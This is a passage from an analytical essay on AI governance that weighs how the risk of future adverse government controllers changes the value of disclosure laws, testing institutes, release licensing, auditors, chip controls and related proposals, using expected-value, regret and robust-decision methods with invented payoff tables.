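The builders in Peterson's model count the system's routine benefits in full, no matter who governs later, but the misuse discount assumes that those benefits disappear under an adverse controller. In the earlier licensing office example (q = 10%, B = 10, H = 40), Peterson's approach raises the expected value from 5 to 6 and the break-even probability of an adverse controller from 20% to 25%.

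Peterson's reason is that better services and smoother administration are valuable under any government. This is true when even a bad ruler wants the institution to do its ordinary job. An autocrat still needs to collect taxes and will probably want pensions to arrive on time. But the reasoning fails when the benefit depends on a controller who shares the institution's purpose, as with an office meant to stop the president's allies from releasing a dangerous model.

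Many institutions are somewhere in between. When the US testing centre stopped publishing in 2026 but went on testing, the government kept much of the benefit and the public lost most of it. If c is the share of the benefit that survives under an adverse controller, then:

expected value = (1 − q)B + qcB − qH

Peterson sets c to 1, while it is 0 in the basic discount. The choice matters most for institutions that are hard to abuse, because most of their discount comes from lost benefits. A testing institute with a benefit of 10, a harm of 2 and a 30% chance of an adverse controller has a discount of 36% if c is 0 and 6% if c is 1.

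### How far the model applies to AI regulators

Peterson's model is still untested. It predicts that after a change of government, contested decisions that still pass review will be more common where AI handles more of the work and where insiders can quickly learn from the system's responses. It also predicts that governments will only partly undo expansions they made during a crisis. Researchers could check both predictions against agency records.

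The model is about AI that governments use, so its numbers don't apply to an office that regulates AI developers. Its main mechanism depends on many similar decisions in which a ruler can search for tricks that pass. A licensing office might judge a few dozen AI models a year, and a president who wants to block one company needs only one refusal. The formal model would fit better if an export office used AI to screen thousands of applications.

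Like Besley and Persson's model and de Figueiredo's games, Peterson's model fixes the chance of a change in power in advance, so it would understate the danger from an AI system that helped an autocrat into office.

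## How to choose when the probabilities are disputed

The misuse discount depends on a probability that nobody can measure well. Reasonable estimates of how long an authoritarian successor alone would control a new US institution run from 3% to 18% of its first ten years. A planner doesn't always have to settle that dispute, because sometimes every estimate in the range leads to the same choice, and some decision rules don't use probabilities.

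### One table, three options

Suppose a planner has enough political support to pass a disclosure law or a release licensing law, but not both. The payoffs in this table are invented. Each is the difference the law would make under a given controller, compared with passing neither law.

| | Faithful controller | Captured agency | Authoritarian successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure law | 4 | 1 | −1 |
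| Release licensing | 10 | 2 | −30 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Either measure would still do some good if the agency were captured. An authoritarian successor could learn a little from the published documents but could do far more harm with the licence.

A planner who ignores the controller compares 10 with 4 and chooses licensing over the disclosure law. With probabilities of 70% for a faithful controller, 20% for a captured agency and 10% for an authoritarian successor, licensing still has the higher expected value, 4.4 against 2.9. But if the probability of a faithful controller is 60% and that of an authoritarian successor is 20%, the disclosure law has the higher expected value, 2.4 against 0.4.

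To find where the choice changes, keep the captured agency at 20% and let a be the probability of an authoritarian successor:

disclosure law = 4(0.8 − a) + 0.2 − a = 3.4 − 5a

release licensing = 10(0.8 − a) + 0.4 − 30a = 8.4 − 40a

The two are equal when a is one in seven, or about 14%. People who disagree about the probability can therefore still agree about the choice. For example, someone who estimates 4% and someone who estimates 12% should both prefer licensing. But reasonable estimates fall on both sides of 14%, so the dispute matters here. The switching point also depends on who else might take over. If 20 percentage points of probability moved from the faithful controller to a hostile administration that let both measures wither, the switching point would fall to about 11%.

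If the planner could pass both laws and their payoffs simply added up, licensing would be worth adding to the disclosure law as long as a was below 21%.

### Choosing without probabilities

Under the worst-case rule, the planner picks the option whose lowest payoff is highest. The lowest payoffs are −1 for the disclosure law, −30 for licensing and 0 for passing neither, so the planner passes neither. Rejecting the disclosure law is hard to defend, since the planner gives up a likely gain of 4 to avoid an unlikely loss of 1.

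A less drastic rule uses regret, the gap between what an option achieves under a given controller and the best that any option would have achieved there. The planner picks the option with the smallest maximum regret:

| | Faithful controller | Captured agency | Authoritarian successor | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure law | 6 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Release licensing | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
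| Neither | 10 | 2 | 0 | 10 |

This time the disclosure law wins. It is never a disaster, and under a faithful controller it forgoes less than doing nothing would.

Changing a single entry can change these verdicts. Suppose courts let presidents do most of the same damage through export and procurement law, so that licensing would add only 5 units of harm under an authoritarian successor instead of 30. Licensing's maximum regret would then fall to 5, making it better than the disclosure law by that measure. It would also have the highest expected value if the probability of an authoritarian successor were below 50%. A planner who follows the worst-case rule would still pass neither law. But if published safety documents would help journalists and judges resist an authoritarian government, the disclosure law's last entry might be +1 instead of −1, and the same planner would pass it.

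Regret also depends on which options are on the list. Suppose someone proposes that the government take over every AI company, with payoffs of 40, 0 and −100. Hardly anyone would choose this, but it raises the best possible result under a faithful controller to 40. The disclosure law's maximum regret becomes 36 while licensing's stays at 30, so adding the takeover makes a planner using the rule switch to licensing. Under expected value, adding an option doesn't change how the others rank.

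The planner can also calculate regret over the disputed probability instead of over the controller. If a is 3%, choosing the disclosure law forgoes about 4 units of expected value. If a is 18%, choosing licensing forgoes 1.3. Licensing therefore has the smaller maximum regret, and would keep it unless the top of the range rose to about 26%. Two planners with the same payoffs and the same rule can thus disagree because one treats the future controller as completely unknown and the other treats the probability as unknown within limits. The second approach seems better wherever there is some evidence about the probability, as there is for authoritarian successors. For captured agencies, which have no usable base rate, the limits would have to be very wide.

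### Testing a plan against many futures

Robust decision making, the method Mengesha recommends for AI policy, uses computers to do this on a larger scale. Its developers at RAND, an American research organisation, wanted planners to ask which actions today would serve our long-term interests across a vast range of plausible futures, instead of asking what the long-term future will bring (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*). In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Lempert (2025) adds that searching for predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous.

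The planner first lists the goals, options and uncertain inputs, and builds a model that connects them. A computer then runs each option through hundreds or thousands of combinations of inputs. Next, the planner looks for what the failures have in common, changes the plan to deal with them, and runs it again. A plan is robust if its regret stays low in most of the combinations.

In an early study of climate policy, Lempert and David Robalino compared a carbon tax, subsidies for clean technology, both together, and neither. Their model had thirty uncertain inputs, and a search program chose 1,611 varied combinations of them. All the combinations reproduced the history of 1950 to 2000, but their emissions by the middle of this century differed by up to tenfold. The tax alone and the combined policy consistently did better than subsidies alone or no policy. The tax alone was best only where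 new technology spread easily or climate change did little damage. The researchers then searched the inputs they had not yet examined for futures that would contradict this result, and found none. They did not study how one legislature could make later ones stick to the plan, which is the problem an adverse controller raises.

Such a model can include the later controller as one more input. Suppose the planner is unsure about three numbers: the probability of an authoritarian successor (3%, 8%, 13% or 18%), the harm licensing would do under that successor (10, 30 or 50), and the good it would do under a faithful controller (5, 10 or 20). Combining these values gives 36 futures. Everything else stays as in the payoff table, and the planner compares the expected values of licensing and the disclosure law in each future.

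Licensing does worse in 12 of the 36 futures. It does worse in one of the nine where the probability is 3% and in five of the nine where it is 18%. The size of the benefit matters even more. Licensing does worse in nine of the twelve futures where its benefit is 5, and in none where its benefit is 20. Given these ranges, a planner who can pay for one more study should probably find out how well licensing works before trying to improve the forecast of American politics.

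The planner might then revise the plan. The law could allow refusals only when a model exceeds a published test score, and it could expire after a few years. Suppose these limits remove 60% of the harm under an authoritarian successor and 20% of the benefit under a faithful controller. The first two rows of the table compare the original licence with the limited one:

| Plan | Futures in which it does worse than the disclosure law | Largest shortfall |
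|---|---|---|
| Original licence | 12 of 36 | 8.0 |
| Limited licence | 12 of 36 | 3.2 |
| Disclosure law now, limited licence only if models become dangerous enough | 1 of 36 | 0.7 |

The limits make the worst failure much smaller, but they don't make failure any rarer. They also lower the value of licensing from 15.5 to 12.6 in the future that suits it best.

Eleven of the limited licence's 12 failures occur where licensing would do little good even under a faithful controller. That suggests another change, shown in the last row. The planner passes the disclosure law now with the licence written into it, but the licence takes effect only if tests show that models have become dangerous enough to justify it. If this trigger works perfectly, only one failure remains.

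A real trigger would not work perfectly. Mengesha points out that false alarms damage its credibility and create pressure to relax the standard, while missed alarms let harm build up unnoticed. Without steady funding, the monitoring behind a trigger can also decay into occasional check-ins. Someone also has to decide whether the tests meet the standard, and an adverse controller could declare the danger early to gain the licensing power, or never declare it to protect a friendly company. The planner would have to add that to the model and run it again.

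The planner must also judge which futures to include. If the planner had left out the benefit of 5, the original licence would have failed in 3 futures out of 24 instead of 12 out of 36. These counts help planners find a plan's weak points, but a plan that succeeds in two-thirds of the futures does not necessarily have a two-thirds chance of success.

### The old case for expecting bad rulers

Planning for the worst controller is an old idea. In *Of the Independency of Parliament*, David Hume endorsed the maxim that whoever designs a government should suppose every man "a knave" who pursues only private interest. Otherwise, citizens must rely on their rulers' goodwill, which Hume considered no protection.

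Hume admitted that it seems strange for a maxim to be true in politics when it is false in fact. He explained that people are more honest in private than in public life. They will do things for a party that they would not do for themselves, because the party approves and they learn to ignore everyone else. Majority voting makes this worse, because if self-interest sways only a majority of an assembly, the whole assembly acts as if it had no honest members.

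Hume also defends executive power in the same essay. The House of Commons could have taken over the whole British government, and he thought it held back partly because the crown had so many jobs to give its members. Critics called this corruption, but Hume considered some of it necessary, and complained that they refused to admit the crown could ever have too little influence. He also saw that the right amount is hard to find because one person holds the crown's power, and people differ in ambition and ability, so a power that is too great for one holder may be too small for the next. Similarly, the powers of an AI licensing office may be too great under one head and too small under another.

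The American debates over ratifying the Constitution centred on similar fears. In *Precautionary Constitutionalism*, the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule quotes an opponent of ratification who wrote as Brutus and proposed as an axiom that the people should never give their rulers a power that would injure the people if used. This is close to the worst-case rule, because it ignores how likely the injury is.

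James Madison, who supported ratification, wanted precautions but rejected that axiom. In Federalist 51 he argued that elections alone would not stop one branch of government from taking all the power, so the Constitution also needed "auxiliary precautions" that gave each branch's officials a personal interest in resisting the others. But he objected when opponents of ratification assumed that the national legislature would do all the harm it could.

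In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that political thinkers had spent too long asking who should rule, and should ask instead how to organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage. In the licensing example, that means reducing the harm (−30) before arguing about its probability (10%). The limited licence is meant to do this, and it lowers the expected harm whatever the probability is.

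### Why the average ruler is the wrong guide

Brennan and Buchanan (1985), in *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis*, argue that people who write constitutional rules should assume officials are selfish, even if most are not. They compare this to hiring a builder. People usually check the builder's reputation and don't believe the builder is a crook, but they still sign a contract written as if that were true, in case they are wrong.

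They add a mathematical reason, which is that harm rises faster than behavior worsens. Suppose a ruler's badness runs from 0 to 10 and the loss to society is badness squared. A ruler has a 10% chance of scoring 10 and otherwise scores 0:

expected loss = 0.1 × 10² + 0.9 × 0² = 10

The average score is 1, and a ruler who scored 1 would cause a loss of 1² = 1. A planner who designed the institution for the average ruler would therefore underestimate the expected loss by a factor of ten.

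Brennan and Buchanan's own example is monopoly. Suppose half of all monopolists charge the most profitable price and the other half charge the competitive price. The best single guess is a price halfway between the two. But the loss from a high price grows with the square of the output it prevents, so the halfway price causes only a quarter of the loss that the most profitable price does. The true average loss is half that amount, because half of the monopolists cause the full loss and the rest cause none.

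This supports some pessimism, but much less than Hume's maxim calls for. In the ruler example, a single ruler who would cause the expected loss of 10 has a score of about 3.2, because 3.2² is roughly 10. That is well above the average score of 1 but far below the worst score of 10, which would cause a loss of 100. Brennan and Buchanan likewise recommend assuming something somewhat closer to the worst case than the average is. A planner who gives the authoritarian successor a separate column has already made this correction, so adding more pessimism to the expected value would count the same danger twice.

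The assumption about rising harm also fits some institutions better than others. As a controller gets worse, the harm it can do with a release licence keeps rising, while the harm it can do with a published safety document levels off. *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Choice*, a later article in the same field, rejects the rising-harm argument and the other standard defences of assuming that officials are selfish.

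Brennan and Buchanan also expect powerful offices to attract people who value power highly, just as the firm that intends to exploit a monopoly most will probably win a government auction for it. They doubt that public-spirited people will want those offices enough to compete. This is another reason to assume a higher probability of an adverse controller for the licence than for the disclosure law.

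### What planning for the worst can cost

Vermeule's *Optimizing Constitutionalism* collects the objections to guarding against every abuse of power. The simplest is that we lose too much by taking such precautions. Madison made this point in Federalist 41, writing that any power to advance the public happiness involves discretion that someone may abuse. Vermeule concludes that the best amount of political abuse is greater than zero, because eliminating all of it would also mean eliminating useful powers. With a 10% chance of an authoritarian successor, the planner who passes neither law avoids all abuse but forgoes an expected gain of 4.4.

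Precautions can also produce the danger they are meant to prevent. Opponents of the Constitution wanted to ban standing armies in peacetime because a ruler might use one against the people. Alexander Hamilton replied that if they blocked the Constitution for this reason, the states would become rivals and raise their own armies, leaving the people with many standing armies to fear instead of one.

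Another such effect is on the officials themselves. Vermeule cites the economist Bruno Frey's claim that a constitution designed for knaves crowds out civic virtue. Strict penalties might weaken the sense of duty that kept most officials honest. They might also suggest to officials that everyone else is cheating, and some people behave well only as long as others do. In one of Brennan and Buchanan's examples, a mildly generous person cooperates only if about 90% of the others are expected to. Constant monitoring may also drive honest people away. A testing institute that treated its scientists as suspects could lose the ones with the best offers elsewhere, and those who stayed might tolerate the supervision because they cared less about the work.

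Vermeule presents this as a possibility and does not estimate its size. It also conflicts with Brennan and Buchanan's auction argument, because weak controls attract people who want to abuse power and strong controls repel people who don't. One way to avoid the conflict is to limit the power of the office instead of monitoring the person who holds it. The limited licence gives a knave less to gain without insulting anyone who works there.

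Limits can also make lawmakers careless. The law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed requiring a larger majority in Congress each time a president's emergency powers come up for renewal. Vermeule objects that members of Congress might grant the powers more readily at first because they know the next vote will be harder to win. Similarly, Congress might pass a broader AI licensing law if the law had an expiry date.

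Some people would rather deal with abuses when they happen. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the power to tax is not the power to destroy "while this Court sits", meaning that judges could strike down a destructive tax when they saw one. For AI licensing, relying on the courts works best against a hostile administration that still obeys court orders. It works less well if a company runs out of money before it wins its case. It hardly works at all against an authoritarian successor, who will try to control the courts first. But rules written in advance have a similar weakness, because judges tend to read them loosely in an emergency.

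The worst-case rule also lets a remote catastrophe determine the choice, so the result depends on which catastrophes the planner thought of. The payoff table counts doing nothing as 0 in every column, which leaves out the disasters that inaction allows. Suppose the planner records total outcomes instead and adds a future in which only a licence would stop a company from releasing a model that does 1,000 units of harm. If the other entries stay the same, the lowest outcome is now −1,000 for both the disclosure law and passing neither law, but still −30 for licensing. The planner who had refused to pass any law now chooses licensing, however unlikely the dangerous release is. Under expected value, a 0.1% chance of that release adds about 1 unit to the case for licensing, and a 1% chance adds about 10. The catastrophe can still determine the choice under this rule, but only if the planner is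 willing to defend the probability assigned to it.

Vermeule's opponents can use this against him, because arguments against precaution can rely on unlikely disasters as heavily as arguments for it. He suggests that too many checks on a president could produce the dictatorship they are supposed to prevent, because a public tired of deadlock might welcome a strongman. *A Fox in the Hedges*, a critical review of his book, notes that he calls this possibility remote yet returns to it repeatedly.

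Vermeule recommends weighing the risks of acting and of not acting together, and taking only the precautions whose benefits outweigh their drawbacks. Some defenders of precaution agree in principle but think decision-makers are too biased to do this well, so a fixed rule in favor of caution is safer. He replies that the biases run in both directions. Someone who has spent years on AI catastrophes may underestimate the harm of a licence in an autocrat's hands, while someone who has spent years on state surveillance may overestimate it. A fixed rule against new powers would correct only the first mistake and make the second worse.

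## How counting the controller reorders real AI governance goals

Real proposals are easier to judge than an invented licensing office because they already specify some of what matters, such as who would appoint the head and what a company could do after a refusal. The planner wants to know how each one ranks against its rivals after counting the people who might run it later. A goal can lose value and still move up the list if the others lose more.

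### Laws that make companies publish and report

Since January 2026, California's disclosure law has also required the largest AI developers to report serious incidents within 15 days, as Gadinis notes. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Illinois has joined California and New York in passing such a law.

Under a faithful controller, these laws let outsiders see risks early and help lawmakers write better-targeted rules later. A captured agency might accept vague documents. An authoritarian successor would learn little from public documents, though it could punish a critic for a late or incomplete report. A hostile president can't order a state attorney general to stop enforcing state law, so most of the benefit would remain after a change of president.

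The main threat to that benefit is a federal law that overrides the states. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan that would do this for three years. Winter and Bullock oppose overriding state laws before Congress has decided what should replace them, because only 27 bills became law in 2023 and a mistake would be hard to reverse. They would still ideally like one set of federal disclosure rules. That would be simpler for companies, but it would replace several independent enforcers with one who answers to the president. The House draft's time limit reduces this risk, because the override would lapse unless Congress renewed it.

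Who receives the information also matters. Winter and Bullock want companies to publish some of it and report the more sensitive parts to a federal agency in confidence. A confidential report may contain more, but if the agency's controller ignores it, nobody outside will know. Disclosure laws therefore move up the ranking if the public can read the documents and the states keep their powers, while confidential reporting gains much less.

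### Public testing institutes

Winter and Bullock want Congress to establish the US testing centre in law, widen its mandate and pay for it properly. A faithful controller would learn what new models can do before the public gets them. Another kind of controller can continue the tests and stop publishing the results, as the centre's own history shows.

Companies can limit the testing centre's findings without capturing it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency (NSA) and two colleagues, notes that testers now see a model only if its developer agrees, and then only one release at a time and under a non-disclosure agreement. An authoritarian successor would value knowing early which models are good at cyberattacks, but the NSA already has a role in measuring that, so the centre would add little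 to the harm.

A testing institute ranks higher if the law guarantees access to models and requires the institute to publish its results, with narrow exceptions for dangerous details. Winter and Bullock also want governments to subsidise independent evaluators. One such evaluator, METR, had access to unreleased models from four companies for a month this spring, according to Gadinis. If several organisations can run the tests, a controller who silences one of them hides less.

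### Power to block a release

Amodei wants a law modelled on aircraft regulation. Every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power would need tests by a qualified third party for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or withdraw a model if it judged the risk unacceptable based on those tests. Amodei insists that this power be limited to the four risks and come with protections against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions.

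Under a faithful controller, such a power could stop a dangerous release, while disclosure would only reveal it. Its limits would also make it harder to misuse than a general power over "unsafe" AI. The fourth risk limits the power least, though. Amodei writes that models already produce most of the code at major AI companies, so an official could use this risk to make a case against almost any leading model. The essay also does not spell out the protections against favoritism. Amodei has a stake in the proposal too, since Anthropic would have to pass the tests and had spent months in dispute with the Pentagon.

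A useful protection would let the government block a model only if the tester reports that it failed. A president who wanted to stop a critic's model would then need the tester's help. Amodei would accept either a government agency as the tester or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The president would control both the test and the decision if an agency did the testing, but with several private testers would have to pressure all of them or openly withdraw their authorisation.

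A Senate bill would create a similar power. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, has been negotiating it with Ted Cruz, a fellow Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block certain advanced models, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws, so it would weaken a goal that holds up well under a bad controller to create a blocking power that holds up badly.

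A right to sue protects a company only if the court acts quickly. The D.C. Circuit left the Pentagon's label on Anthropic in place while the case continued. If a company wins a year later, its model may already be obsolete. The bill could address this by requiring a decision within weeks or letting a judge suspend the block in the meantime.

*Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) reports that Thune hoped on 14 September to introduce the bill soon, but that President Trump insists on sole authority to regulate AI. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that the talks had stalled by 29 September and that it was unclear whether senators could introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election.

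Rasser proposes a security review agency with its own emergency powers, safeguards against capture, and one process for every developer. American and allied governments would also recognise each other's reviews. This mutual recognition might restrain a bad controller more than Rasser claims, because a president who blocked a model that Britain had just passed would have to explain why. The emergency powers make a bad controller less restrained, because they are harder to limit in law.

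A broad power to block models ranks much lower as a goal once the planner considers who might control it later. A narrow power may keep its rank, but only if courts enforce its limits.

### A regulator that the industry pays for

American brokers answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that the industry funds and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed something similar for AI. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, companies would submit models up to thirty days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. The tests would be voluntary at first and later a condition of selling in the United States. Within days, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan on the same template and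 that the White House was reviewing it. In September, Gadinis wrote that the Treasury's version would report to a Treasury official.

A faithful controller would gain expert staff and a budget that doesn't depend on Congress, but capture is a serious danger. The Council on Foreign Relations piece compares the arrangement with credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA's rules require more public governors than industry ones, but public governors can also have conflicts of interest, and a board's priorities can shift as those conflicts change. The piece therefore recommends keeping AI companies' money out of standard-setting and letting them pay only for shared testing equipment.

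That would help against capture, but not against a president who can dismiss the official in charge. Once the tests become compulsory, whoever controls the body can block a release. The body would also have early access to models from every leading developer, so foreign spies would target it and an authoritarian government at home would want to control it. Counting the future controller lowers this goal's ranking, mostly because of the compulsory stage, and a voluntary version would fall much less.

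### Standards and auditors outside the government

Gadinis wants an independent board to write safety standards and a profession of auditors to check that each company follows them. The model is accounting, where professional bodies set up a committee in London in 1973 to write international standards. For 25 years the people it served ran it like a club. The SEC then refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. In 2001 the committee became a board independent of the industry that paid for it. Members worked full time, gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a foundation they didn't control. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators has had one power over the board, which is to veto appointments to it. More than 140 jurisdictions now require its standards.

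Under a faithful controller, this goal would achieve less than a blocking power, because an auditor can report a failure but can't stop a release. Despite some remaining risks, it rises in standing when we count the future controller, because a hostile president would inherit very little. A private board would own the standards, and the auditors would work for private firms. The president could still refuse to recognise the standards, or demand changes in return for recognition. The SEC used that kind of leverage to make the accounting board independent, and a later government could use it to make an AI board obedient. Companies could also capture the auditors by choosing lenient ones.

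The White House already has a weaker version. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed what Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord had no dates until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines that the companies have now accepted:

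| What each company has promised | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Its own staff team to watch the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| An outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| A public timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| A compliance review by an independent committee of the board (an aim only) | 31 January 2027 |

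The commitments remain voluntary, and the companies have set no date for the auditors to finish. The standards are internal, so an auditor may be checking a company against rules the company wrote. The accord gives a later controller almost no legal power, but a later president could drop it without asking anyone. Informal influence is harder to judge. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force that agreed on the dates. One of its vice chairs, Emil Michael, wrote the Pentagon's memo against Anthropic.

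### Chips and data centres

A registry of large computing facilities would help a faithful controller find out who can train advanced models. A captured agency might leave gaps in it. An authoritarian successor would inherit a list of targets, but large data centres are hard to hide, so the list might save it only a few months. Counting the future controller therefore barely changes the registry's ranking if it lists only buildings and owners. The registry would rank lower if it also recorded customers and what they ran, because a new government could not easily collect years of those records.

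Export controls restrict who abroad can buy advanced chips. Amodei credits them with much of the American lead over China and wants to expand them. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, thinks they worked reasonably well but shows how such powers grow. Within about two years, the Biden administration went from restricting a narrow range of products to regulating the spread of advanced chips and models worldwide. Ball also notes that the bureau in charge never had enough money and relied on outdated computers. A hostile administration can loosen the controls, and one that wants to punish a company can already use export law, as Anthropic found out in June. Expanding chip controls would therefore add little misuse at home, so they rank slightly higher once the future controller is counted.

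Monitoring built into the chips themselves is much more dangerous, so it falls sharply in the ranking. It could detect harmful uses of any model, including those that users download and run on their own machines. Ball objects that this would be a government-mandated security flaw at best, and at worst would let the government watch all AI computing on those chips. Ball cites the American telephone system, where a legally required wiretapping capability helped Chinese hackers get in. A chip that reports only its location is less of a threat, but a later government might be able to add functions with a software update.

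### A national project and an international enforcer

Winter and Bullock describe a proposal by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, for an AI "Manhattan Project". The government would ban private companies from working on transformative AI and spend trillions of dollars on its own programme, perhaps starting in 2027 or 2028. A faithful controller could protect the models from theft, slow down when tests went badly, and end the race between American companies.

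Counting the controller lowers the project's standing more than that of any other goal, because every adverse controller would find the project more useful than any other institution considered here. A captured project might give its contractors a monopoly. A hostile president would control the country's most capable models, and no company would be left to refuse an order, as Anthropic did, or to sell equally good models to the president's critics. A project that started in 2028 would also come under a new president within a year or so.

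An international body could order a halt in several countries at once, which no national regulator can do. How easily it could be misused depends on how many governments it takes to start an action. If one is enough, a dictator could use the body against exiles and foreign rivals, as some do with Interpol. If several must agree, and a company can appeal to judges whom no single member appointed, misuse becomes much harder, but it also becomes harder to act in time. A hostile American president could withdraw the United States or stop its payments, but the other members could continue.

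Amodei suggests something looser, a coalition of democracies that share chips, coordinate safety rules and keep full authority over their own affairs. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression. The essay covers how countries could join but not what happens if a member turns authoritarian after it has received chips. An expulsion rule could stop future deliveries, but the coalition would have to agree on it while every member still qualified.

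### Whose options does state capacity keep open?

Some goals give the government more experts, better information and more flexible powers to use for whatever turns out to be necessary, rather than creating a particular regulator. *Radical Optionality* makes the fullest case for this. Because building capacity takes years, Winter and Bullock want governments to start now and spend almost without limit on it.

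They argue that even if the money for a measure had a 95% chance of being wasted, a 5% chance of making the most important invention in history go better would justify the cost many times over. This argument works only if the 95% is merely waste. If it included a 5% chance of misuse that did as much harm as the measure could do good, the expected value would be zero before counting the cost.

Winter and Bullock want to keep options open for "democratic governments". But those options pass to whoever governs next, including a president who intends to end elections. Some of them would be more useful to that president than to a faithful controller, because laws and courts restrain a faithful controller more.

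Their answers include oversight by elected politicians and leaving out emergency powers. They also argue that many kinds of capacity protect citizens without giving the government an equal ability to threaten them. Finally, they suggest allowing officials to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. The government would need benchmarks to test for this, and Congress would prohibit systems that failed them.

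The rule about illegal orders comes closest to dealing with the problem of the future controller, because it would take options away from a bad one. But a bad controller might choose who runs the benchmarks. The rule would also do little against a ruler who changes the law first. It would work best against a hostile administration that tried to break existing law in secret.

Winter and Bullock's point about uneven capacity holds for some of their proposals but not all. Skill at testing models is much more useful for preventing accidents than for persecuting anyone. It also depends on staff who can resign, whereas a database remains available to whoever takes over. Flexible legal definitions are more of a problem. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and a few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model whose final run apparently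 cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock therefore want an agency to define "frontier model" and update the definition. A faithful agency would keep up with the technology, but an adverse one could extend the definition to cover a critic's product or narrow it to exempt a friend's.

They also suggest making security standards a condition of federal grants and contracts. That would protect models from theft but also give a later president another reason to cut off a disfavored supplier. The rating for general state capacity therefore depends on the kind of capacity. Expertise and published information rate well, secret information less well, and powers that officials can widen on their own rate badly.

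### Private certifiers

Ball has a broader worry about capture. A central AI regulator would attract lobbying from doctors, teachers, lawyers, media companies and any other group whose income AI threatens. They could ask it to slow AI down or require a licensed professional to check an AI system's work. Ball thinks technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules that keep out competitors. If so, a captured AI agency might serve the industries that AI disrupts instead of the industry it regulates, and planners who watch only for people friendly to the big developers would miss this.

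Ball would let the government authorise several private organisations to certify AI developers. Developers could choose whether to join, and those that met a certifier's standards would be protected from lawsuits over harm customers caused by misusing their models. Competing certifiers could try different methods and replace one another if they did badly.

This would limit what an adverse controller could do. A company that lost its certificate would lose its legal protection, but it could still sell its models and apply to another certifier. But the government would still authorise and oversee the certifiers. Winter and Bullock point out that private systems of this kind need a capable public office to decide who may regulate, so an adverse controller could threaten the certifiers instead of the companies.

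The private system also does less good under a faithful controller, because it can't force a reckless company to join. Winter and Bullock consider this decisive once AI becomes dangerous enough, since no group of companies can legally force another company to take part. Ball's approach therefore looks better to a planner who worries more about the later controller than about one careless developer. The private and government systems could also be combined for a time, with private certifiers doing most of the checking while the government builds its knowledge but not its powers.

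### Goals that gain value when control is bad

A planner who assumes a faithful controller will see little point in limiting what the government does with AI, because a faithful government would seldom do those things anyway. Under an adverse controller the same limits may prevent serious harm. H in the discount formula then becomes negative. If a limit is worth 1 unit under a faithful controller and 5 under an adverse one, and the chance of an adverse one is 20%:

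misuse discount = 0.2 × (1 − 5) = −80%

The expected value is 1.8, almost twice the face value, and it rises as the outlook for democracy gets worse.

Amodei proposes several such limits. Fully autonomous weapons would have to respond to courts and legislatures as well as commanders, and the government could not use them at home. Congress would close a gap in privacy law that lets agencies buy Americans' data and analyse it in bulk. Anyone facing regulatory or legal action would have the right to advice from an AI at least as capable as the one the government uses against them. That would help a small company answer a long technical report from an agency with hundreds of specialists.

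These limits can fail when people need them most, because an authoritarian successor may ignore or repeal them. A legal ban on buying data is easier to evade than a weapon's built-in requirement for a second authority's approval, so technical limits may outlast legal ones. Both kinds of limit may sometimes stop a faithful government from doing something it has good reason to do. Amodei would still allow autonomous weapons against foreign armies.

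Whistleblower protection also becomes more valuable, because employees may be the only people who know that a company has hidden a danger or that an official has asked it to break the law. The government's own model testers need this protection as well. SB 53 protects only employees who work on catastrophic risks. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill from Senator Chuck Grassley, would protect anyone who told an appropriate government agency about a serious danger. Congress had not passed it when Winter and Bullock wrote in April 2026. A hostile or captured agency is the wrong place to send such a report, so the protection would be more useful if it also covered reports to Congress, state authorities and courts.

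Quick access to a court has the same quality. It makes almost every other goal safer, because someone must be able to enforce the limits on the narrow blocking power, the auditors and the registry. These protections are easiest to pass while a faithful controller is in office, when they also seem least necessary.

### The goals side by side

Each score in this table is a judgement of the difference a goal would make compared with not having it, on a scale where a broad blocking power under a faithful controller is worth 10. The scores are conditional on the goal succeeding politically.

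| Goal | Faithful controller | Hostile administration | Captured agency | Authoritarian successor | Main reason for the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and incident laws | 4 | 2 | 1 | −1 | States can go on enforcing them |
| Public testing institute | 6 | 2 | 1 | −3 | Tests may continue in secret |
| Broad power to block releases | 10 | −4 | 2 | −30 | One official can stop any model |
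| Narrow power to block releases | 8 | −1 | 2 | −12 | Named risks and courts limit it |
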